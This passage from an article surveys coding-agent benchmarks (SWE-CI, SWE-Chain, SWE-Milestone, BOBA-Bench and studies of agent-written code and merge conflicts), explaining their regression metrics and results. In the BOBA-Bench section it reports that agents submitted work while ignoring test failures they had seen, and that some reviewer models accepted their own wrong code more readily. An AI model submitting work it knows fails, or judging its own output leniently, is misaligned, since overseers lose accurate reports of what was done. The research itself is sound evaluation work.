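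Independent work used three times as many requests without solving more tasks overall. It also seems to have broken slightly more existing behaviour, but the difference is about seven repositories and could easily be chance. The results also suggest a difference between bug fixes and features, but 29 bug fixes are too few to establish it.

### Up to 20 rounds on one codebase: SWE-CI

TensorBench and WideSWE start every task from code that human developers wrote. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent's own changes accumulate. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent starts from a base version of a real Python project, and the target version is one that the developers reached later. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart.

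The researchers searched GitHub for projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars and a set of tests. From these they selected pairs of versions, a base and a target, that differed substantially but needed the same outside packages, so that both could run in one environment. In 137 of these pairs, the tests ran and the target passed at least five more tests than the base. The researchers kept the 100 longest pairs, which come from 68 repositories.

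The agent has to make the base version pass the target version's tests. Two agents, usually running the same model, share the work. The architect writes requirements and the programmer writes code:

1. An outside program runs the target version's tests on the current code and lists those that should pass but do not.
2. The architect reads the failing tests and the code, then writes down at most five of the most urgent requirements. It describes the behaviour it wants and leaves the implementation to the programmer.
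3. The programmer edits the code to meet those requirements. It may read the tests but not change them.
4. The process starts again from the edited code, until every test passes or 20 rounds are over.

Neither agent is allowed to run tests, so the programmer finishes each round without knowing whether it has broken anything. Any damage shows up only in the next round's list, where newly broken tests appear alongside tests for features not yet built. The architect's instructions favour changes that make many tests pass and repairs to low-level shared code, but they do not prioritise tests that used to pass. A regression may therefore go unfixed for several rounds while the programmer builds on top of it.

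**Normalized change.** To score the code after each round, Chen and colleagues count the tests it passes and compare that number with the base version's. If n is the number of tests passed, the score a is:

```
if n >= n_base:   a = (n - n_base) / (n_target - n_base)
if n <  n_base:   a = (n - n_base) / n_base
```

Suppose the base version passes 80 tests and the target version passes 100:

```
code passes 95:   (95 - 80) / (100 - 80)  =   0.75
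code passes 60:   (60 - 80) / 80          =  -0.25
```

A score of 1 means that the agent has closed the whole gap, and a score of -1 means that no test passes any more. The score uses two different denominators so that every project fits on this scale, however many tests it has. As a side effect, a test counts for different amounts above and below the starting point. In the example, each test above 80 adds 0.05, while each test below 80 subtracts 0.0125.

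The formula also uses only the total, so gains can cancel out regressions. Code that passes 15 of the 20 new tests and all 80 old ones scores 0.75, as does code that passes all 20 new tests but fails five old ones. These outcomes are very different for users, because in the second case something that used to work no longer does.

**EvoScore.** The researchers then average the scores from all N rounds, giving later rounds more weight:

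```
EvoScore = (g*a1 + g^2*a2 + ... + g^N*aN) / (g + g^2 + ... + g^N)
```

Here g (gamma in the paper) is a number of at least 1. With g = 1 the result is an ordinary average, and as g grows the last round counts for more and more. Two invented runs of three rounds show the effect:

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, g = 1 | EvoScore, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
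| Early success, then decline | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

EvoScore is based on the reasonable idea that badly organised code becomes harder to change, so an agent that takes shortcuts should do worse in later rounds. But a low late score can also mean that the agent broke old tests or that the remaining requirements are the hardest. All the model families made most of their progress in roughly the first four rounds, which fits the second explanation. EvoScore is therefore a better measure of overall progress than of regressions.

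Chen and colleagues report a zero-regression rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no passing test in any round. In the version of their paper that covers 18 models, most had a rate below 0.25, meaning they broke something in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, had a rate above 0.5. The version that covers 20 models also describes regressions as a particular weakness.

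This is a strict measure, because a single broken test in a single round spoils the whole task, even if the agent repairs it in the next round. A modest risk per round is enough to produce low rates. If the risk were the same in every round, and independent of earlier rounds, it would work out as follows:

| Zero-regression rate | Risk per round, if tasks take 20 rounds | Risk per round, if tasks take 10 rounds |
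|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.50 | 3.4% | 6.7% |

Stronger models tend to finish in fewer rounds, so they have fewer chances to break something. Some of their advantage in the zero-regression rate may therefore come from working fewer rounds, not from a lower chance of regression in each round. Flaky tests could also lower every model's rate. The researchers' task selection did not include repeated test runs to remove them, and a flaky test has many chances to fail over 20 rounds.

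### Chains of releases and milestones

Other benchmarks of long histories divide the work differently. SWE-CI sets only the start and end points and lets the architect choose the steps between them. SWE-Chain follows the versions that developers published, and SWE-Milestone groups developers' changes into larger goals. SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues (2026), uses invented tasks instead of a real project's history.

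| Benchmark | Unit of work | What the agent carries forward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | A round with up to five requirements | Its own code | Most models break something in over three-quarters of histories |
| SWE-Chain | An upgrade to the next release | Its own code, in a new session for each release | On average, roughly one old test breaks for every two upgrade tests that pass |
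| SWE-Milestone | A group of related commits | Its own code and development history | New features keep coming, but control of regressions stalls |
| SlopCodeBench | An invented extension to a program | A program it built from scratch | Measures decay in code structure and growing wordiness |

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) covers 155 upgrades in 12 chains from nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest. A model wrote each upgrade's specification by comparing the release notes with the developers' actual code changes. The agent then upgrades the code it produced in the previous step. The grading program runs the new release's tests on the agent's code from before and after the upgrade. Some tests check the upgrade itself, and the others count as regression tests if they passed before it.

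The benchmark combines the two counts into a figure called precision:

```
precision = upgrade tests passed / (upgrade tests passed + old tests broken)
```

An agent that passes 80 upgrade tests and breaks 20 old ones has a precision of 80%, whether the project has 200 other tests or 2,000. One minus precision is therefore neither a test-level nor a task-level regression rate. The calculation also counts each break only in the step where it happens, so a test that is still failing at the next release no longer counts as a regression, even though the fault remains.

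Average precision across nine combinations of model and agent program was 65.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, at 80.6%. These figures include one chance per upgrade to repair errors that stop the code or its tests from loading. That single attempt made a large difference:

| Model | Precision without the repair | Precision with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.4% | 80.6% |
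| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 64.9% |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the repair roughly halved the number of old tests broken per upgrade test passed, from about 0.48 to 0.24. Many of the broken tests must therefore have come from code that did not load, which a developer would notice at once. The remaining regressions are more worrying, because the program runs but gives wrong results.

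Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, argue that releases are too coarse, since one can bundle hundreds of commits, and that single commits are too fine, since many only correct a typo. They used a model to group the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each with a coherent purpose, and to identify which milestones depend on others. The agent receives the milestones as a stream of tasks on one codebase.

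Deng and colleagues tested 12 models and scored them on both completed features and avoided regressions. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38.03% in the continuous setting, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. As the work went on, agents kept adding working features at a steady pace but did not get better at avoiding regressions. The researchers describe a snowball effect, in which errors pile up faster than the agents fix them and spread to tasks that depend on the faulty code.

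This is the clearest evidence among these benchmarks that regressions accumulate. It does not fully separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of harder tasks later in a project. Separating them requires an experiment on building over unnoticed mistakes, such as BOBA-Bench.

SlopCodeBench is the least directly relevant to regressions. According to Deng and colleagues, it tracks how a program's structure erodes and its code grows wordier as an agent keeps extending it. Such code may be easier to break, but worse structure does not necessarily make a test fail.

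### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Broken tests turned up in 16% to 45% of patches in TensorBench and in 4% to 16% of repositories in WideSWE. In SWE-CI, most models broke something in over 75% of histories. Comparing these figures doesn't show whether agents have become better or worse, or whether one kind of work is safer than another, because the percentages have different denominators and at least four other differences affect them.

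A regression rate for one change and a rate for a whole history are on different scales. In TensorBench, Claude Opus 4.7 broke an existing test in 16.1% of its patches. If it made 20 changes in a row with that same independent risk, only about 3% of the histories would be free of regressions, far below SWE-CI's rates of 0.25 or 0.5. This calculation doesn't predict how the model would do in SWE-CI, where the changes and the tests are different.

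Larger test suites find more breaks. Suppose a patch breaks one in every 200 of the behaviours that a test could check. A suite of 50 tests, each checking one behaviour picked at random, has a 22% chance of detecting a break, while a suite of 250 has a 71% chance. The same patch is therefore much more likely to count as a regression in a well-tested project. Going by the percentages for WideSWE, 32 of its 253 repositories have no regression tests, so no break there could count.

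An agent can repair a break only if it finds out about it. WideSWE's agents could run the existing tests while they worked. TensorBench's agents were instructed not to, but some did anyway. In SWE-CI, agents received a list of failing tests after each round. In SWE-Chain, they could repair loading errors once per upgrade, which SWE-Chain reports can raise precision by 8 to 14 points. Some of the gap between TensorBench and WideSWE may therefore reflect access to tests rather than the tasks themselves.

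The benchmarks tested different generations of models. TensorBench's strongest agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while WideSWE tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lower figure in a newer benchmark could reflect better models, easier tests or both. The 30.2% task-level rate from Alonso and colleagues lies within TensorBench's range, but it comes from a much smaller open model working on different tasks.

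Comparisons within one benchmark avoid most of these problems, because the tasks, tests and rules stay the same. TensorBench and SWE-Chain both include two pairs of successive models:

| Newer model compared with older | Patches that broke a test, TensorBench | Precision with the repair, SWE-Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 27.1% to 16.1% | 64.9% to 80.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 36.7% to 23.6% | 72.2% to 80.1% |

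Both benchmarks show an improvement for both pairs, even though they use different programs and count regressions differently. This is fairly good evidence that these newer models break less existing behaviour than their immediate predecessors. Newer models don't always improve, however, as GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex. Long unattended work is also still not safe, since even the best model in TensorBench broke an existing test in about one patch in six.

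## An experiment on building over unnoticed mistakes

SWE-Milestone could not fully separate the effect of an agent's earlier mistakes from the effect of harder tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at Amazon designed to separate the two and to test whether agents write code that is hard to build on. The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent 20 requests in a row on one program without telling it how any of them went. The researchers then rerun some of the requests on different starting code to see what makes them fail.

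### Twenty requests without feedback

The requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The researchers grouped consecutive commits in each project until a group changed both tests and other code. They kept a group as a request if its changed test files contained at least one targeted test. Twenty consecutive requests make a chain, and the benchmark has 280 chains. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

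Language models wrote the request texts from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked issues, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three families then compared each text with the hidden tests, and the researchers kept only texts that all three accepted. No human has reviewed the texts yet. Two models tried the requests on the developers' code, and both failed about 20% of them. These requests are spread over most of the chains, but agents passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than other requests, so they don't explain the main results.

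Each chain runs as follows:

1. The agent starts a new conversation with one request and the code that its previous request left behind. It remembers nothing of the earlier requests, although it can read the project's commit history.
2. It edits the code, runs any tests it likes and submits when it considers the request done.
3. A separate grading program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, leaving out tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete.
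4. The next request starts whatever the result, and the agent never learns the result.

A submission is a silent miss if it fails the tests for the current request. The grading program also checks each submission for regressions. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI each attempted every chain eight times.

A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. It counts as clean if it is complete, the agent's code for each request passed that request's tests when submitted, and no passing test ever broke. The last column gives the share of attempts in which at least one passing test broke, even if the agent later fixed the problem.

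| Model | Complete | Clean | Broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
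| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |
| Average | 51.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% |

On the first attempt alone, completion ranged from 38% to 67%. The agent program around the model does not seem to cause the failures. Four of the models also ran 58 of the chains in three other agent programs (Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi), and none of the models completed more chains there than in the simple program used for the main experiment.

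### How small failure rates add up

Cuadron and Gupta report that the models complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Most of the drop comes from small risks adding up, as they do over the rounds of SWE-CI. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

The same calculation works for individual models. On its first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 had its first failure (a silent miss or a regression) at about 2.8% of the requests it reached with everything still working. For Claude Opus 4.8 the rate was about 6%. If these rates were the same at every request, the share of clean chains would be:

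```
Claude Opus 5.5:   (1 - 0.028)^20  =  0.57    measured: 0.56
Claude Opus 4.8:   (1 - 0.060)^20  =  0.29    measured: 0.28
```

For all ten models, the calculation overestimates the share of clean chains by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The rate is not exactly constant, though. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five, and no model's rate was lower at the end than at the beginning.

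The calculation stops at the first failure, so it doesn't measure whether mistakes make later work harder. A chain fails even if its only mistake is small and affects nothing else. The low completion rates therefore show that agents make mistakes and leave them in place. Showing that those mistakes do further damage requires comparing agents' results from different starting code.

Agents leave most mistakes in place. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 1,697 had a failure at some point, and only 360 of those ended with every test passing. Of the individual tests that failed, only 27% passed again, usually within one or two requests. Nobody had told the agents anything was wrong, so they had no reason to look for these faults.

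### The same request on different starting code

The researchers tested whether agent-written code is a worse base than human code by giving models the same request on two versions of a project. Developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the model itself had written them in the other, retrying each request until its code passed the hidden tests. On the model's own code, success on the next request changed by between -3.6 and +0.8 points across eleven models, with an average drop of about 1 point. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for three models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2).

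This gap could be too small because the comparison leaves out the projects where each model struggled most. It includes a model on a project only if the model had passed all the earlier requests, which ruled out between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects for each model.

The researchers also removed 14 chains after seeing results. In each one, a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on human code. They concluded that the tests depended on details of the developers' implementation that the requests had not mentioned. That is a good reason to drop a test, but removing these chains also excluded cases in which agent code was worse to build on.

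The researchers took code containing an unnoticed mistake and issued the next request as if nothing had happened. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so that the original mistake would not count twice. Across five models, the next request's failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher than after a request that had passed.

That difference overstates the harm. A request that follows a miss may be harder than one that follows a success, because difficult changes to the same part of a program often come close together. For three models, the researchers therefore added another control, in which the same model attempted the same request starting from the developers' own code at that point in the project's history. Both runs use the same request and tests, so the request's difficulty cannot explain the difference in results.

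| Next request fails | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an unnoticed mistake | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as in the row above, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Difference between mistake and developers' code, in points | 8.7 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| 95% interval | -2.2 to 20.4 | 5.7 to 24.8 | 12.4 to 27.2 |

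Claude Fable 5's original 18-point difference falls by about half, and the interval for the remainder includes zero. GPT-6 Astra's difference falls from 24 to 15 points, and Kimi K3's doesn't fall. Unnoticed mistakes probably make later requests more likely to fail, but how much more likely is still quite uncertain.

The compared runs also differed in other ways. Runs with a mistake continued the conversation in which the model had made it, while runs on the developers' code started a new conversation. This probably matters little, since starting a new conversation on the broken code raised Claude Fable 5's failure rate by 4 points and hardly changed Kimi K3's. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with different reasoning settings on the developers' code. Each model had only two attempts per request.

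Even when the next request did not touch the code involved in the earlier mistake, the difference was 25.8 points for Claude Fable 5, 21.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 14.0 for Kimi K3. This is hard to explain, because if the harm came only from building directly on a faulty function, the difference should have been much smaller. The intervals are very wide (5.7 to 51.5 points for Claude Fable 5), so the result may be noise. Alternatively, the mistakes may affect the rest of the program in less direct ways.

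Failure rates also rose with the number of unrepaired mistakes. Claude Fable 5 failed 12.7% of requests that built over one mistake and 36.1% of those that built over two. But requests that built over several mistakes came later and in chains that were already going badly, so some of this rise reflects harder chains.

### What breaks, and who decides

Going by the hidden tests alone, agents broke existing behaviour in 44.4% of first failures, meaning that at least one test that had been passing now failed. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so a grader that ran only the targeted tests would have accepted the work.

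The agent mostly broke its own earlier work. Of the 731 first failures with a regression, 624 (85%) broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. The most recent of those requests was typically three back. The agent had written that code in a conversation it could no longer see, and the tests for it were hidden.

A case from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, shows how this happens. Request 8 was for three decorators, labels put above a function to change how the program treats it. A function labelled only with `@app.argument` or `@app.option` should become a command under its own name. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly.

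Request 9 required the decorators to also work together on one function. The argument and option decorators were to add definitions, and `@app.command` was to complete the registration. The request did not specify what should happen to a function with only one of the decorators.

| Labels on the function | After request 8 | After the agent's work on request 9 |
|---|---|---|
| `@app.option` alone | becomes a command | does not become a command |
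| `@app.command` and `@app.option` together | not yet supported | becomes one command |

Before editing, GPT-5.6 Sol looked through the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the decorators had been added in the latest commit, which was the model's own work on request 8, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote the two decorators, ran the project's 41 application tests, which all passed, and submitted. The new hidden test passed, but two tests from request 8 now failed, and they were still failing at the end of the chain.

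The agent's reading of request 9 was understandable, since only 12 of 24 graded attempts across all the models passed. A developer would probably have avoided the mistake because the tests for request 8 would already have been in the project. In BOBA-Bench, the hidden tests are never added to the agent's codebase, and agents are instructed not to modify tests. The program therefore grows over 20 requests while its visible test suite hardly changes in size.

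How far the results apply to ordinary projects depends partly on whether the agent can see the tests for earlier requests. In one version of the comparison between human and agent code, the researchers left those tests in the project. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with reliable data, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on both human and agent code. These models had failed only about 5% to 7% of such requests without the tests, so the visible tests prevented most of the failures. Some of the benefit may have come from names and conventions the agent could read in the tests.

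The researchers had models label the causes of all 4,787 failures in the first attempts, in two passes. In the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol read the request, the agent's work, the failing tests and the developers' change. It attributed about a third of the failures to the tests. In the second pass, Claude Fable 5.1 reran those cases and the ones GPT-5.6 Sol had left unlabelled. The last column below combines the first-pass labels with the paper's counts of the second-pass changes.

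| Cause, share of all failures | First pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 27.8% | 31.0% |
| Left part of the request undone | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| Used the wrong logic | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Did not connect the new code properly | 6.9% | 10.7% |
| Other mistake by the agent | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Tests at fault | 33.3%, suspected | 16.6%, confirmed |
| No label | 2.9% | 4.1% |

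Regressions are the most common cause of a chain's first failure in both passes (44.0% in the first and 48% after the second). They are less common among later failures, where agents more often fail to carry out the new request.

The labels are only a rough guide, since two models given the same instructions in an earlier round chose the same label in just 55% of cases. The second pass rechecked only failures that GPT-5.6 Sol had not blamed on the agent, so it could correct cases where the tests were wrongly blamed but not cases where the agent was. A fair estimate of faulty tests could therefore be above 16.6%.

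When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% if the failures had been unrelated. This could be because some requests are hard or because some have unfair tests. However, another model or another attempt passed nearly all of these requests when starting from correct code, so few of the tests are impossible to satisfy.

### The agent's own tests, and a second model's opinion

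The agents ran some kind of test before 97% of the 55,487 submissions the researchers examined. But submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

These figures are close partly because most submissions had a passing run. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the figures imply that about 61% of all submissions had one, and that those without one failed about 9.1% of the time. The failure rates with and without a passing run therefore still differ by less than one percentage point. Agents may test more thoroughly when a request is hard, which would hide some of the benefit of testing, but a passing run is clearly weak evidence that the work is correct.

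This probably happens because an agent tends to test the behaviour it had in mind when writing the code. In the Cleo case, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed that the decorators worked together but didn't check that each still worked alone.

Agents also sometimes ignored failures they had seen. In a separate sample of 300 silent misses from an earlier version of the experiment, at least 43 (14%) involved a test that had already failed in the agent's own output and was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

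Asking another model to review the work does not help much either. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong implementations and a correct one for each of the same requests. The reviewers received the code without its author's name and could write and run tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
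|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models, but it still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra caught more of them only because it rejected more implementations of every kind, right or wrong. The three OpenAI models also accepted their own wrong implementations much more often (68% to 82%) than those of other models (37% to 52%).

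This was a hard test for a reviewer. Every wrong implementation came from an agent that considered it finished, so most of the easy-to-spot mistakes were already gone. Some of the "wrong" code may also have failed only because a test was unfair. The result suggests that a second model often misses the same mistakes as the first, but it does not mean that model review is useless on ordinary code.

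### One message after a failure

Since agents rarely find these mistakes themselves, the researchers tested how much it helps when someone else finds them. They reran all 280 chains with one change. Whenever a hidden test for any request so far failed, the agent got a new conversation with the latest request and a message that external verification had failed. The agent was not told what was wrong and had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

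| | Complete, no message | Complete, with message | Broke a passing test, no message | Broke a passing test, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average of ten models | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

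Completion rose for every model, by 1 to 22 points, and the interval for the increase excluded zero for seven of the ten. But the share of attempts that broke a passing test also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points. An agent that starts a new conversation has to work out what the earlier code was meant to do before repairing it, and every extra edit can break something. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra calls to the model per chain.

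In an earlier version of the experiment, where the agent kept its conversation history, a successful repair seemed to remove the harm to later work. Claude Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7% of the time after repairing a mistake and 22.7% of the time after failing to repair one. Agents are more likely to repair simple mistakes in easy parts of a program, so the repair itself probably explains only some of that difference.

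Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when it was given the names of the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when it was told only that something had failed. Repeating the less specific message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. Naming the tests also led to larger changes, and 12.0% of those repair rounds broke another test, compared with 7.2% for the less specific message.

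The hidden tests determined when the message was sent, so the gain is roughly the most that this kind of message could achieve. A real user would notice only some of the mistakes and would sometimes complain about correct work. The researchers simulated such false complaints with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in continuing conversations. Complaining about one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while complaining about half of them removed most of the benefit.

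### Is agent-written code a worse base?

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a larger penalty for building on agent-written code. They turned 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks into pairs of tasks. For the first task, they deleted the contents of the functions that the original issue concerned, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent write the missing code. The same agent then tried to solve the original issue, once on its own code and once on the developers'.

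Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The abstract of *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published in 2026 gives drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points for the same four models. On the 406 tasks where all four models could be compared, the average drop was about 5.5 points.

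Patel and colleagues guarded against the possibility that agents were simply building on unnoticed mistakes. They kept the agent's code only if it passed all the regression tests and still failed all the targeted tests for the original issue. The code was therefore verified, in the sense that it passed the available tests, and agents still did worse when building on it.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, however. In BOBA-Bench's comparison of human and verified agent code, models succeeded about 94% of the time, so there was little room for a large drop. It helps to compare failures instead:

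| Study | Failures on human code | Failures on verified agent code | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, ten models | 5.6% | 6.4% | 16% |
| Patel and colleagues, four models | 48.8% | 54.3% | 11% |

The two penalties are similar in relative terms. Failures were so rare in the first study that its results are also compatible with no penalty for most of the models. The studies may therefore be measuring the same modest effect, which amounts to many more points on harder tasks.

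Differences in testing probably contribute as well. Patel and colleagues looked for what predicted when an agent would succeed building on the developers' version but fail building on its own. Changes to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors raised the odds by a factor of 1.83, while the inherited code's complexity and length were not predictive. An agent might, for example, return an empty value where the developers' code raises an error. Both versions passed the existing tests, so nobody would have noticed the difference until a later change depended on the error.

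A difference like that is arguably also an unnoticed mistake, which the tests were too weak to catch. BOBA-Bench uses tests written for each feature the agent has just added, while the tests in the other study were written for a whole file and might hardly exercise the rewritten functions. Better tests could therefore shrink the gap, but they are unlikely to close it, since a model that examined the failures could trace only 20.6% of them to such a difference.

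The follow-up task in the study by Patel and colleagues was also closer to the agent's code than in BOBA-Bench, because the issue always concerned the functions that the agent had just rewritten. In BOBA-Bench, only 29% of requests used or changed something that the previous request had introduced, although most involved editing one of the same files.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third comparison, using 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), almost the same average drop as in the study by Patel and colleagues.

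But in two-thirds of cases here, the inherited code already failed some test from an earlier task. Pan and colleagues also looked only at code that passed all the earlier tests, leaving out tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved. In that comparison, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (interval -0.5 to +6.1). This is consistent with BOBA-Bench's finding that failing code causes most of the damage.

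Both experiments used small Python projects, with a median of 1,744 lines in the one by Pan and colleagues. The study that found a penalty even for verified code used much larger programs in ten languages, where the tests cover a smaller share of what later work might depend on. It also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Running the newer models on those larger programs, while keeping the tests for each earlier change in the project, would show whether the penalty comes from program size, weak tests or the models.

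## Experiments on patches that pass alone and fail when merged

In the experiments on sequential work, the agent could at least read the code left by earlier changes. When two agents work in parallel, they start from the same version of a program and neither sees the other's edits. Each patch can be correct on its own, but merging them can still break the program.

### How a clean merge can break a program

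A version control system such as Git merges two patches by comparing each with the version they both started from, called the base. Where only one patch changed a passage, the system keeps that change. If both patches changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a textual conflict, and someone has to decide what the lines should be. If the edits don't overlap, the merge is clean. The system compares only the text and doesn't run the program.

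Suppose a shop keeps its prices in a database, and a lamp costs 100. Agent A has to make price lookups faster. It adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and it changes the existing function for updating a price so that it also deletes the old copy. Agent B has to add a bulk update that changes many prices at once. For speed, its new function writes directly to the database. This is safe in the code B can see, because there is no cache in it. Then someone merges the two patches and cuts the price of the lamp to 80:

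| Step | Patch A alone | Patch B alone | Merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the lamp | 100, copy kept | 100 | 100, copy kept |
| Cut the price to 80 | Ordinary update, copy deleted | Bulk update | Bulk update, old copy still there |
| Look up the lamp again | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Agent A relied on every price change going through one function, but agent B added a second way to change prices. The two patches edit different lines, so Git merges them cleanly. The merged code runs but does the wrong thing, which makes this a behavioural conflict.

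Human teams have the same problem. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) describes a case based on jsoup, a Java library for web pages. A text-cleaning function removed extra spaces twice, and two developers each noticed the repetition. One deleted the first call and the other deleted the second, so the merged program no longer removed extra spaces. The paper uses a definition from 1989, under which two changes conflict if the merged program fails to meet the requirements that each change was supposed to meet.

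Build conflicts fall between textual and behavioural conflicts, because the branches merge cleanly but the result doesn't build. According to *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025), two earlier studies found that most build conflicts occur because one branch removes or changes a declaration that the other still uses. In Java, the compiler reports a missing function before the program runs. Python has no such step, so the same mistake may go unnoticed until the program reaches the faulty call.

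*Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) studied nine open-source projects and reports that 33% of the conflicts were build or test failures after a clean merge. Its tool, Crystal, merges developers' saved work in the background, builds it and runs the tests, so developers learn of conflicts before they publish. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) counts only textual conflicts in agents' patches, which is much easier but leaves out cases like the price cache.

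### Counting only the failures that merging causes

A failing test on merged code does not prove that the patches interfere with each other, since one of them may have been faulty already. A 2026 benchmark for parallel coding agents therefore runs the same tests on each patch alone and on the merged code. Its interference count is the number of tests that fail on the merged code but on neither patch alone. A test of a new function can't pass on a patch that lacks the function, so it makes sense to compare it only with the patch that adds it. Three tests for the shop show how this works:

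| Test | Patch A alone | Patch B alone | Merged code | Interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary update changes the price | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| A bulk update changes a price already looked up | No such function | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Prices have two decimals | Pass | Fail | Fail | No, patch B was already faulty |

The third test shows why the set of tests has to stay the same. If the grading program ran that test only on the merged code, it would count patch B's own fault as a new failure caused by the merge. The benchmark's first grading procedure produced false interference, and the researchers corrected it before reporting their results.

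The count can also be too low if no test reveals the conflict. Da Silva and colleagues generate tests automatically and use a similar rule, in which a test signals a conflict if it passes on the base and on each change alone but fails after the merge. Their best combination of test generators found only 9 of 28 known conflicts, though it raised few false alarms.

### From planted changes to real pull requests

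The first of the benchmark's three tiers consists of small artificial programs with planted interface changes. In one program, four helper functions put brackets around values. One task adds four new functions that each call a different helper, while the other renames some of the helpers. For renames, and for changes that give a helper an extra required argument, the number of failures equalled the number of changed helpers. This is the expected result, so the tier mostly confirms that the failure count works.

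The second tier uses real changes to Django. Only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of accepted pull requests showed interference after the grading correction.
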